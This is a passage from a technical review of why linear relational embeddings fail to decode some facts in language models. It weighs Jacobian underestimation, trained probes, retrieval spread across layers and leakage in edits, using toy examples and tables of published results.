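| Person → father | 0.07 | 0.04–0.11 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Person → mother | 0.14 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Pokémon → evolution | 0.15 | 0.06–0.32 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Company → headquarters | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Task → tool | 0.29 | 0.16–0.47 | 0.76 | not tested |
| Superhero → archnemesis | 0.30 | 0.15–0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
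| Product → company | 0.31 | 0.26–0.36 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Linear maps fail to decode the chief executive, father and mother relations under every choice that these studies tried. Causality scores are also low for these relations, so a faulty constant can't fully explain the failure. But between 28% and 39% of edits succeed, so W still carries some information about these relations.

Pokémon evolutions and archnemeses probably fail too, but the evidence is weaker. Each has fewer than a hundred facts, and more than half of the edits for archnemeses work. Results for headquarters and product makers vary too much with the model or the settings to count as firm failures. Tools fail only when the LRE has to produce the answer itself.

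## Does failure show that the model computes the answer nonlinearly?

A failed LRE doesn't by itself show that the model computes the answer nonlinearly. Hernandez and colleagues draw this conclusion about chief executives. Because none of their linear methods works for this relation, they infer that the model uses some more complicated, nonlinear procedure. However, the case for an LRE rests on three separate claims:

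- The answer is linearly present in the subject state. One matrix and one constant turn the state into the answer for every subject of the relation, including subjects that played no part in finding them.
- The model's own map is close to linear. Across the relation's subjects, the later layers act on the subject state much as one matrix and one constant would.
- The Jacobians recover this map. Averaging them at eight subjects and multiplying by β gives roughly the right matrix.

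If all three claims are true, the LRE should succeed, so a failure means that at least one is false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone. The model's map could be linear and the Jacobians a bad way to estimate it. Or the model's map could be nonlinear, even though a linear map might still decode the answer from the state.

### How a Jacobian can miss a straight line

Suppose that the subject state is a single number x and that the model computes f(x) = tanh(4x), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The relation's subjects are guitarists, all at x = −1, and trumpeters, all at x = 1. The outputs are −0.999 and 0.999, so a straight line with a slope of 0.999 fits every subject. But the LRE's slope comes from Jacobians taken at these two points, where the curve is almost flat and its derivative is about 0.005. They don't reflect the steep rise between the points, so the LRE's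 slope is about 186 times too small.

Averaging more Jacobians doesn't help, because averaging removes errors that differ between subjects, and here the derivative is too small by the same amount at every subject.

A slope that is too small doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In this example, a positive output means "trumpet" and a negative one means "guitar". If four of the eight example subjects are trumpeters, the constant b is zero, and even a tiny slope gives the right sign. If six of them are trumpeters, b is positive, and the output for a guitarist is negative only if the slope is large enough to outweigh b. The table shows the results for a guitarist in this second case, for tanh(4x) and for the gentler curve tanh(1.5x).

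| | tanh(4x) | tanh(1.5x) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the line through both points | 0.999 | 0.905 |
| Derivative at both points | 0.005 | 0.271 |
| Ratio of the two | 186 | 3.3 |
| Constant b | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| LRE output for a guitarist at β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| LRE output for a guitarist at β = 2.25 | 0.48 | −0.29 |

On the gentler curve, the LRE wrongly gives "trumpet" at β = 1 and correctly gives "guitar" at β = 2.25. On the steeper curve, β would have to exceed 92 to correct the answer.

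GPT-J seems closer to the gentler curve, at least for the four relations that Hernandez and colleagues measured. They took pairs of subjects and compared how far the final state really moves from one to the other with how far the averaged Jacobian predicts it will move in that direction. The true change was larger by these average factors:

- athlete to sport: 2.5
- object to superclass: 3.1
- country to capital: 4.2
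- first name to birthplace: 4.3

This fits the rise in mean faithfulness from 0.43 at β = 1 to 0.59 at β = 2.25. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the underestimate to layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, so making a subject state longer has little effect on the output.

But LREs work well on all four of these relations, with faithfulness between 0.76 and 0.92, so an underestimate of this size doesn't make a relation fail. No one seems to have published the factor for fathers or chief executives. It would have to be much larger to explain their low scores, because Rohweder and colleagues tried values of β up to 5 for each relation, and both still scored below 0.1.

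The factor could also differ between directions. Suppose the state has two coordinates, and the model applies tanh(1.5x) to one and tanh(4y) to the other. The first needs a β of about 3.3 and the second a β of about 186. With β at 3.3, the second coordinate is close to zero in the output. With β at 186, the first is about 50 when it should be 0.9. This problem would probably be worst for relations whose answers depend on many directions, which may be the case when the answers are hundreds of different names. It might explain the failures on fathers and chief executives, but this is untested.

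### Maps trained on the model's probabilities

One way to avoid the problems of Jacobians is to train the map. Valer and colleagues do this for questions about sentences, such as "What is the tense of the previous sentence?", each with a short list of possible answers. Their map has a weight vector w and a constant b for each answer y. It turns the hidden state h at the end of the sentence into probabilities:

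q(y) = exp(w(y)·h + b(y)) / Σ exp(w(y′)·h + b(y′))

They train it to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's own probabilities p,

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

averaged over the sentences. The divergence is zero if the map gives exactly the model's probabilities. This is a stricter test than faithfulness, which looks only at the top answer. For comparison, Valer and colleagues trained another linear classifier, a support vector machine, on the model's top answers alone. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for a sentence's language, both methods matched its top answers equally well, with an F1 score of 0.98. But the divergence was 0.79 for the support vector machine and 0.06 for the map trained on probabilities.

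Each of the four datasets has 8,000 to 10,000 sentences, with a fifth kept for testing. The table gives F1 scores against the models' own answers, using states from the middle layer. In the "shuffled" columns, the training data pair each sentence's state with the answer for a different sentence.

| Question (number of answers) | Llama, trained map | Llama, shuffled | Gemma, trained map | Gemma, LRE | Gemma, shuffled |
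|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (20) | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Tense (3) | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Subjective or not (2) | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| True or false (2) | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The LRE does about as well as the trained map only on truth. The clearest cases of linearity that it misses are tense on both models, and language and subjectivity on Llama.

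The LRE may fail on some questions partly because the Jacobians underestimate the change more severely for them. Valer and colleagues tried values of β up to 5, and 5 was the best value for language, tense and subjectivity on Llama, whereas the best value for truth was 2.5 on Llama and 3.5 on Gemma. An even larger β might therefore have helped. Underestimation can't be the only problem, though, because the best β for tense on Gemma was 2.5 and the LRE still failed. Another possible reason, besides the difference in prompts, is that the LRE used only five examples.

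Linearity seems to depend on the model as well as the relation. The trained map reproduces Llama's answers about language almost perfectly, but does much worse on Gemma, which often gets the language wrong. Even for tense, where the F1 scores are equal, the divergence is 0.02 on Llama and 0.23 on Gemma. Some of that gap probably comes from Gemma's greater confidence, since an error raises the divergence more when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

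The trained map does no better than the shuffled one on subjectivity in Gemma. The collapse score there is 0.91, which leaves almost nothing for a map to decode, so the failure is not evidence that Gemma computes the answer nonlinearly. The other seven collapse scores lie between 0.05 and 0.57.

These results are good evidence that answers can be linearly decodable when an LRE fails, but weaker evidence that the model's own map is linear. The trained map is applied to a state that the model computed from the sentence alone, but the answers come from a separate run in which the instructions precede the sentence. The state is therefore not a step in the computation that produced the answers. The four questions also differ from the father relation because each has at most 20 possible answers.

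### A nonlinear network whose facts are linear

A nonlinear network can store its facts in a form that an LRE decodes exactly. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives a mathematical construction of such a network, with one layer, N subjects and R relations. Every possible answer has a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each 1 or −1. A subject's vector consists of the codes for all its answers, one block after another. Miles Davis's vector might contain the codes for "trumpet", his birthplace and his father, in that order.

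The prompt also contains a token for the relation, whose vector holds the relation's number j. Attention adds the two vectors together, and a small MLP then has to return block j and delete the others. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For each entry v in block i, the MLP computes

ReLU(v − 2|j − i|) − ReLU(−v − 2|j − i|)

In the requested block, i equals j and the result is v. In every other block, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from a number that is at most 1, so both terms are zero. For example, suppose block 1 contains a 1, block 2 contains a −1, and the requested relation is relation 1. Block 1 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and block 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0.

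The network is nonlinear because the relation's number determines which entries survive. But once the relation is fixed, the MLP copies one block, which is a linear operation on the subjects' vectors. The derivative is also the same at every subject, with 1 for entries in the chosen block and 0 for all others. An LRE estimated from a single subject would therefore be exact at β = 1, even for fathers.

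The small transformers trained on 4,096 invented subjects also learned to store the subjects' answers in a form that linear maps could read. To test whether the transformers use this format, the researchers used the linear maps to swap one of a subject's answers for another. The transformer generally gave the new answer for that relation and kept its answers for the other relations. The researchers also froze a trained transformer and used the linear maps to write a new set of random facts into the subjects' vectors. The frozen transformer gave many of the new answers, so its MLP must have learned to select answers from the subject's vector instead of memorising particular facts.

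A control experiment with the same kind of facts produced the opposite result. The researchers fixed the subjects' vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the network. The network could still memorise every fact, though for 16 relations it needed vectors with at least 512 entries instead of 128. But linear maps fitted to the subjects' vectors did no better than chance on new subjects. A random vector identifies the subject but contains none of the answers about it, so the later weights have to look them up.

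So two networks can answer the same questions equally well, even though a linear map can read the answers from the subjects' vectors in only one of them. Rohweder and colleagues point out that real models may combine both kinds of storage, with early layers looking up facts and adding them to the subject state in a linear form. Perhaps models do this for a musician's instrument but look up the father's name only later. The LRE would then fail for the father even though the model can name him, as happens in GPT-J.

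### What trained maps find in real models

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* also tests trained linear maps on five real models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B. For each relation, the map learns from 80% of the entities to turn the subject state into a vector pointing in the same direction as the output vector of the answer's first token. The score for each remaining entity is the reciprocal rank of the correct token among the whole vocabulary, which is 1 if the token comes first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. The table averages these scores over relations and models.

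| Category | Entities | Relations | Mean reciprocal rank before the first layer | Mean reciprocal rank at the best layer | Correct token first at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 1,312 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 328 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 442 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

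Many facts are therefore linearly present in these models, but the results don't settle whether this is true of the relations that LREs fail on. The researchers asked for each person's father, mother and spouse when they compiled their data, but the seven relations they tested for people include none of these. The data on companies doesn't include chief executives either.

Some other relations are similar, such as a company's main founder and headquarters, or a film's director, producer and screenwriter. The published results include these only in category averages, which could hide a complete failure on one relation. If founders scored zero and the other five company relations averaged 0.70, the company average would still be 0.58. Films have the lowest average, which might be because names are difficult and several film relations have people as answers, or because there are only about 350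 films to learn from.

A second test used facts from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata, and kept only the facts that each model answers correctly. The correct token ranked first for about 85% of people's languages but only 30 to 40% of their birthplaces. The birthplace result suggests that a trained map can decode some answers even when many are possible. Still, many people share a birthplace, whereas fathers in these datasets are nearly all different.

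Trained maps also fail on some relations. Those of Christ and colleagues averaged only 0.42 on held-out facts, compared with 0.30 for constant answers. Their 79 relations include fathers, mothers and chief executives, but each of these has only about 90 to 100 facts, which is little training data. The maps also have to give the true name, which GPT-J itself often fails to produce, so a poor result on these relations would be weak evidence that the model computes the answer nonlinearly.

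The ridge regressions of Lu and colleagues are closer to what is needed because they used several hundred fathers, but their score doesn't measure how often the maps produced the right name.

### Could another model with the same predictions be linear?

Two networks can give the same probabilities for every text and still have different hidden states. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, a relation is linear in the final states of all such networks or of none, so its linearity there does not depend on how a particular network arranges its vectors.

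The main idea is simple in the standard case. Let f(x) be the first network's final state after text x, and f′(x) the second network's. Assume that the final states span every direction in the space, and that the differences between the output vectors of tokens do too. If both networks have the same number of dimensions and the same predictions, there must be an invertible matrix A such that

f′(x) = A f(x)

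Now suppose a relation is linear in the first network. If s is the subject and sq the subject followed by the rest of the prompt, there are a matrix L and a constant d with

f(sq) = L f(s) + d

Multiplying by A and replacing f(s) with A⁻¹f′(s) gives

f′(sq) = (A L A⁻¹) f′(s) + A d

The matrix and the constant have changed, but the relation is still linear. The same argument works in the other direction, so a relation that is nonlinear in one network is also nonlinear in the other.

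Marconato and colleagues extend this to networks with different numbers of dimensions and to states that don't span the whole space. In these cases, only the part of the final state that affects the predictions has to correspond between the networks. For example, if every output vector has a zero in its third coordinate, one network could store a father's name in linear form in the third coordinate of its final state, while another with the same predictions stores nothing useful there.

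The theorem applies only weakly to LREs, because they usually read the subject state at a middle layer, and networks with the same predictions can have quite different middle layers. The final state at the subject's name is also a poor source of facts. On GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that the LRE for an athlete's sport worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, then became much less faithful. They suggest that the later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. In another of their tests, the prompt listed only names and sports, so the sport was itself the next word. Faithfulness then kept improving in the later layers, which fits this explanation.

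Choosing an unsuitable layer can therefore make a relation look nonlinear. Layer choice is unlikely to explain the result for chief executives, since no layer of GPT-J gives a good LRE for that relation.

### Can a trained map learn the task by itself?

A trained map may learn to solve the task itself instead of revealing what the model has computed, which is why Hernandez and colleagues preferred Jacobians.

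An extreme case comes from a transformer for database tables rather than language. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) reports linear probes that read properties such as which table a cell belongs to. The probes scored at or near their maximum when the network had random weights, and training the network raised their scores by less than 0.014. The input contained the information and each layer passed it on to the next, so a high probe score didn't show that the network had learned to compute anything.

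The objection matters for the questions about language and tense. A sentence containing "will" is often about the future, and its hidden state probably still contains information about its words, so a trained map could learn the connection between those words and the tense. The shuffled baseline doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the connection between words and answers. A better control would be to train the same map on the hidden states of a model with random weights.

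The result for subjectivity on Llama is harder to explain in this way. Llama is bad at this task, with an F1 score of 0.63 against the true labels, slightly below the 0.64 for always choosing the more common label. But the trained map matches Llama's own answers with a score of 0.88. A map that had only learned to detect opinions would not reproduce so many of Llama's mistakes. Although the map was trained on Llama's answers, it can reproduce Llama's mistakes on new sentences only if the hidden state contains information that predicts them.

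The objection is much weaker for fathers, because learning the fathers of 500 people doesn't reveal the father of anyone else. A map could still learn that Italian musicians are more likely to have a father called Giovanni, so a fair test would compare the map's accuracy with that of guesses based on country and century of birth. If the map did much better than these guesses on new people, the names would have to come from the subject states.

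### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

A comparison with a nonlinear probe would help show why LREs fail on fathers and chief executives, but no published study seems to have made one for these relations. Researchers could train a linear map and a small MLP on the same subject states, then test both on other people and companies. Both would predict the model's final state o, which the decoder head would turn into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. A classifier with a fixed list of answers wouldn't work, because most test answers would not appear in the training data.

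The test needs a model that answers enough of the questions correctly, which makes LLaMA-13B a better choice than GPT-J. LLaMA-13B correctly names about 676 fathers but only 156 chief executives. That is probably too few chief executives to train a nonlinear probe, so the test would need a longer list of companies.

| Linear map | Nonlinear probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The answer is linearly present, and the Jacobians are a poor way to find the map |
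| Fails | Succeeds | The state contains the answer in a form that a linear map can't read |
| Fails | Fails | The state doesn't hold the answer in a form shared across subjects, or there are too few examples |

If only the nonlinear probe succeeded, that would be good evidence for the explanation Hernandez and colleagues propose. The comparison would be fair only if the linear map had enough training facts, which one could check by seeing whether its score was still rising as facts were added.

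If a linear map and a nonlinear probe both failed, the result would be harder to interpret. The model's later layers get the right answer from the subject state and the rest of the prompt, so a nonlinear function that does this must exist. But it may depend on facts stored in those layers' weights, as in the small transformers with random subject vectors. A probe trained on other people's fathers couldn't learn those facts, however flexible it was. The model might also retrieve the father's name over several layers, or from tokens other than the subject's last token, in which case no probe of a single subject state could find it.

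## Is the answer retrieved over several layers, so that no single state holds it?

Retrieval over several layers could explain why LREs fail to decode a company's chief executive or a person's father, but nobody seems to have tested this directly for these relations. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that there are too many people and companies for a model to encode linearly at any one layer, so it may use several. An LRE uses the state from only one layer, so it would miss part of the answer.

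### How a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter most for recalling a fact. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the model's answer, then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value. Restoring the state at the subject's last token often brought the answer back, at any of a range of layers. When they also prevented the MLPs from responding to the restored state, this stopped working at early layers but still worked at later ones. This suggests that MLPs use the early state to look up facts about the subject, and that the later state already contains the results. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern for GPT-J.

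However, restoring a state can bring the answer back even if that state only identifies the subject and later layers look up the answer. The lookup may also involve many layers. When researchers restore MLP outputs instead of whole hidden states, they usually restore several neighbouring layers together. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) restore ten layers at a time in an example where noise lowers the model's probability of answering "Seattle" for the Space Needle's location from 0.923 to 0.001.

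Geva and colleagues traced how the answer reaches the last token of the prompt after the early MLPs have added facts to the subject state. They stopped the last token from attending to certain other tokens, over five layers at a time in GPT-J and nine in GPT-2. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, mainly at earlier layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, at middle and upper layers. The drop was 40% if the first token of the prompt stayed visible, because these models depend on the first token regardless of what it is. So the last token first receives information about the relation and then gets the answer from the subject.

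To see where the answer arrives, Geva and colleagues applied the decoder head to what attention adds to the last token's state at each layer. They counted an extraction whenever the top token was the model's final answer. Attention extracted the answer at one or more layers for 77% of prompts in GPT-J and 68% in GPT-2. For these prompts, this works out to an average of about 2.5 extracting layers in GPT-J and 3.2 in GPT-2. In GPT-J, MLPs at the last token also produced the answer for 41% of prompts.

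Retrieval at several layers is therefore normal. The prompts in this test come from CounterFact, as do many of the relations that LREs decode well, so retrieving a fact at two or three layers can't be enough to make an LRE fail.

### Small contributions that add up

Models also combine many weak sources of evidence. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, traced separate attention heads in Pythia-2.8b. For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of component that raise the score of "Italy":

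- **Subject heads** attend to the Colosseum and add facts about it, whatever the relation. One such head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- **Relation heads** attend to "is in the country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and do both jobs.
- **MLPs** at the last token promote many countries, again whatever the subject.

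Most of these components would give the wrong answer by themselves. "Italy" wins because it gets points from all of them.

This division resembles the two parts of an LRE. The relation heads and MLPs add roughly the same vector for every subject, which the constant b can represent. A subject head multiplies the subject state by a fixed matrix, so it contributes to W. If all the subject heads read the same state, their sum would still be one linear map.

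But heads at different layers read different versions of the subject state. If we write s₁, s₂ and so on for the subject state after each layer, and treat the attention weights as fixed, the total is roughly

o = W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + … + b

An LRE takes only one of these states as input. It can still work if the later states are nearly linear functions of that one, but an MLP that looks up a new fact between two layers can break this near-linearity. Chughtai and colleagues' published examples are mostly about sports, countries and capitals, so they don't show whether this happens for fathers.

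### What one subject state leaves out

An LRE can miss information from four places:

- **Later enrichment.** The Jacobian covers the MLPs after the chosen layer, but only their response to small changes near the eight example subjects. If a later MLP recognises a ninth company and adds the name of its chief executive, nothing in those eight Jacobians needs to reflect this.
- **Earlier reading.** Other tokens may already have taken information from the subject before the chosen layer.
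- **Earlier tokens of the name.** The last token of the prompt can attend to "Miles" as well as "Davis".
- **The examples in the prompt.** They tell the model what kind of answer to give, but the LRE includes only their average effect, through b.

The examples in the prompt seem to matter least. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their LREs to subject states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, the LREs did about as well as before.

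The earlier tokens of a name could matter much more than the last one. Suppose each name has two tokens, with states u and s that are each either 1 or −1. The model computes o = s + 4u and answers that the father is called John if o is positive and David if o is negative. The LRE uses only s. If the example subjects are balanced, 4u averages to zero, so the LRE is o = s. For a person with s = 1 and u = −1, the model gets −3 and answers "David", while the LRE gets 1 and answers "John". The LRE is right for only two of the four possible names, and no positive β changes that, even though the relation is linear in s and u together.

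Real models depend mainly on the last token of the name. When Geva and colleagues let the last token of the prompt attend to only one token of the subject's name in GPT-2, the prediction usually remained if that was the last token. Otherwise its probability typically fell by 50 to 100%. The other tokens also contribute. In GPT-J, hiding the last token of the name reduced the share of prompts with an extraction from 77% to 41%, and hiding the whole name reduced it to 28%.

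Some individual names are also exceptions. Meng and colleagues found that "Madame" was the decisive word for locating Madame de Montesson, and that no single token had a strong effect for another subject. Averages over many facts could hide a relation in which such cases are common.

### Leakage in edits

The order in which the model reads the subject also affects LRE scores. Suppose the last token reads Miles Davis's subject state at layers 10, 14 and 18, and these readings add 2, 3 and 2 points to "trumpet". For guitarists, the same readings add the same points to "guitar". We estimate an LRE from four trumpeters and four guitarists and apply it to Miles Davis. Separately, we replace his state with a guitarist's and let the model continue. The table shows the scores for different choices of layer:

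| Layer | LRE: trumpet | LRE: guitar | After the edit: trumpet | After the edit: guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 0 |

At layer 16, the last token has already collected 5 points for "trumpet", and the edit can't remove them. It changes only the reading at layer 18, so it fails even though the new state is exactly right. The LRE still gets the right answer at this layer. Its constant gives both instruments 2.5 points, the average of the first two readings, and W adds the last 2 points to "trumpet". At layer 20, nothing reads the subject state any more, so W is zero and the LRE gives the same output for every musician.

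Hernandez and colleagues call this problem leakage. As in the toy case, causality on GPT-J falls at an earlier layer than faithfulness. Inserting the other subject's whole state starts to fail at about the same layers as the LRE's edits, so a low causality score at a late layer is weak evidence about the LRE itself. Leakage may not be the only cause, though, because Chanin and colleagues found a similar pattern even when they edited every layer.

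Leakage from earlier readings is a poor explanation for the low causality scores of the chief executive, mother and father relations. Those scores come from edits at layers 6 to 8 of GPT-J, and the last token gets most of its information about the subject in later layers, so it should have read little about the original subject before the edits. The original subject could still influence the answer through the earlier tokens of its name. One could test this by replacing a company's whole state at layer 6 with another company's, as suggested earlier for stars, and checking whether the model names the other company's chief executive.

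### Faithfulness at each layer

The toy case suggests another reason why the LRE for an athlete's sport fails after about layer 17 of GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues think that the later layers discard facts about the subject, but the LRE would also fail if the last token had already received the information it uses from the subject by then. This fits an analysis by Geva and colleagues, in which the subject's tokens stay relevant to the prediction until about two-thirds of the way through the model, which would be around layer 19 in GPT-J.

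Faithfulness keeps improving when the prompt lists only names and sports, but this doesn't decide between the two explanations. In these prompts the sport comes directly after the name, so the subject state and the final state belong to the same token. The subject state gets closer to the final state with every layer and equals it after the last one. The LRE should therefore improve in the later layers whether or not the model normally discards the sport.

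A bad choice of layer is very unlikely to explain the failures on chief executives and fathers. No layer of GPT-J gives a good LRE for chief executives. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers of OLMo-3-7B, from 5 to 23, and none gave a good LRE for fathers.

These sweeps don't rule out retrieval over several layers, because they test each state separately. One objection is that each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so if several layers each add part of a chief executive's name, the state after the last of them should contain the whole name, unless something has overwritten it.

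But that state may come too late for an LRE. Suppose the MLPs look up the name between layers 8 and 18, while the last token reads the results between layers 12 and 20. An LRE at layer 8 comes before the lookup, which its Jacobians can't reproduce for new companies. An LRE at layer 18 comes after most of the reading, so its Jacobians are too small. The layers in between have both problems, so no layer gives a good LRE. Capitals would avoid this if the model looked them up before it started reading them.

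This explanation would also make the failure partly nonlinear, since the MLP lookup is nonlinear. It predicts that a trained linear map could decode the chief executive from a late subject state, whether or not the model still reads that state.

### Newer models

The stages of recall may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs matter most in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more than the MLPs in Qwen-based models. An explanation of LRE failures that depends on MLP lookups might therefore not apply to Qwen-based models.

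*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) provides the closest evidence that information tends to be more widely distributed for relations with many possible answers. Popovič and Färber studied three Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B, with one to eight billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of 16 relations a text expresses, using what each attention head adds just before the model produces the object.

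The classifiers were less precise for relations with more distinct objects in Wikidata. This is a better measure of answer range than counting the objects in a small dataset. They were also less precise for relations where their evidence came from more heads. Both results fit the suspicion of Hernandez and colleagues, but only loosely:

- The classifiers identify the relation and don't have to name the object.
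- The number of heads describes which inputs a classifier relies on, and the model itself may use others.
- Many heads can sit in the same layer, so more heads doesn't necessarily mean more layers.

The results for constellations also show that recognising a relation is different from decoding its object. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier recognised the constellation relation with an F1 score of 0.99, although LREs for constellations are mediocre on both GPT-J and OLMo-3. The score for "part of" was only 0.40.

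### A linear map from several states

A direct test would give a linear map more than one state to work with. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, come closest. They rewrite everything a transformer does with a particular prompt as a sum over its tokens. Leaving out constants, the output at token i is

yᵢ = Tᵢ₁x₁ + Tᵢ₂x₂ + …

where xⱼ is the input vector of token j and Tᵢⱼ is a matrix. To get these matrices, they freeze the attention weights and the other nonlinear parts of the model at their values for that prompt. They then average the matrices over three examples of a relation and apply them to new subjects. On Pythia-1B, the result matched the model's answer more often than the LRE did for most of the relations they tested. For the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods were close to guessing.

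The improvement may come from how TensorLens linearises the model rather than from the extra tokens. The LRE uses the derivative of a nonlinear function, whereas TensorLens uses the function's output divided by its input. In the earlier tanh(4x) example, the output divided by the input is exactly the slope of the line through the guitarists and trumpeters. The derivative badly underestimates this slope. Keeping only the subject's last token in the sum would show how much the other tokens add.

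TensorLens also doesn't combine states from different layers. The trained maps of Valer and colleagues and of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* cover many layers but take only one layer at a time as input. No published study seems to have fitted a joint map across layers for fathers or chief executives.

Such a map would add up contributions from every layer and every token of the name:

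o = Σ W(ℓ, t) x(ℓ, t) + b

where x(ℓ, t) is the hidden state of token t after layer ℓ. With 28 layers and two tokens, this takes about 940 million weights on GPT-J, far too many to learn from a few hundred fathers. Researchers would first have to compress the states to a small number of coordinates. They could then compare three maps with the same total number of coordinates, testing each on new people whose fathers the model can name:

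1. A map from the best single subject state.
2. A map from the subject states at all layers.
3. A map from all tokens of the name at all layers.

If the first map failed and the second worked, the answer would be linearly decodable from several layers together but not from any single layer. If only the third worked, the missing information would be in the earlier tokens of the name.

If all three failed, the answer could still be retrieved over several layers. The father's name might be stored in the weights of later layers and appear only at the last token of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found signs of such storage in attention. For 39% of the extractions in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2, one head links "iPod" to "Apple".

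Researchers could also test this case on the model itself by hiding the subject from the last token from a certain layer onwards, and repeating this for every starting layer. They would record how many layers of access the model needs to answer correctly for each relation. Geva and colleagues' results are averages over many relations, so they don't show whether fathers and chief executives differ from capitals. If the model needed access over many more layers for fathers than for capitals, that would be good evidence that it retrieves fathers more gradually.
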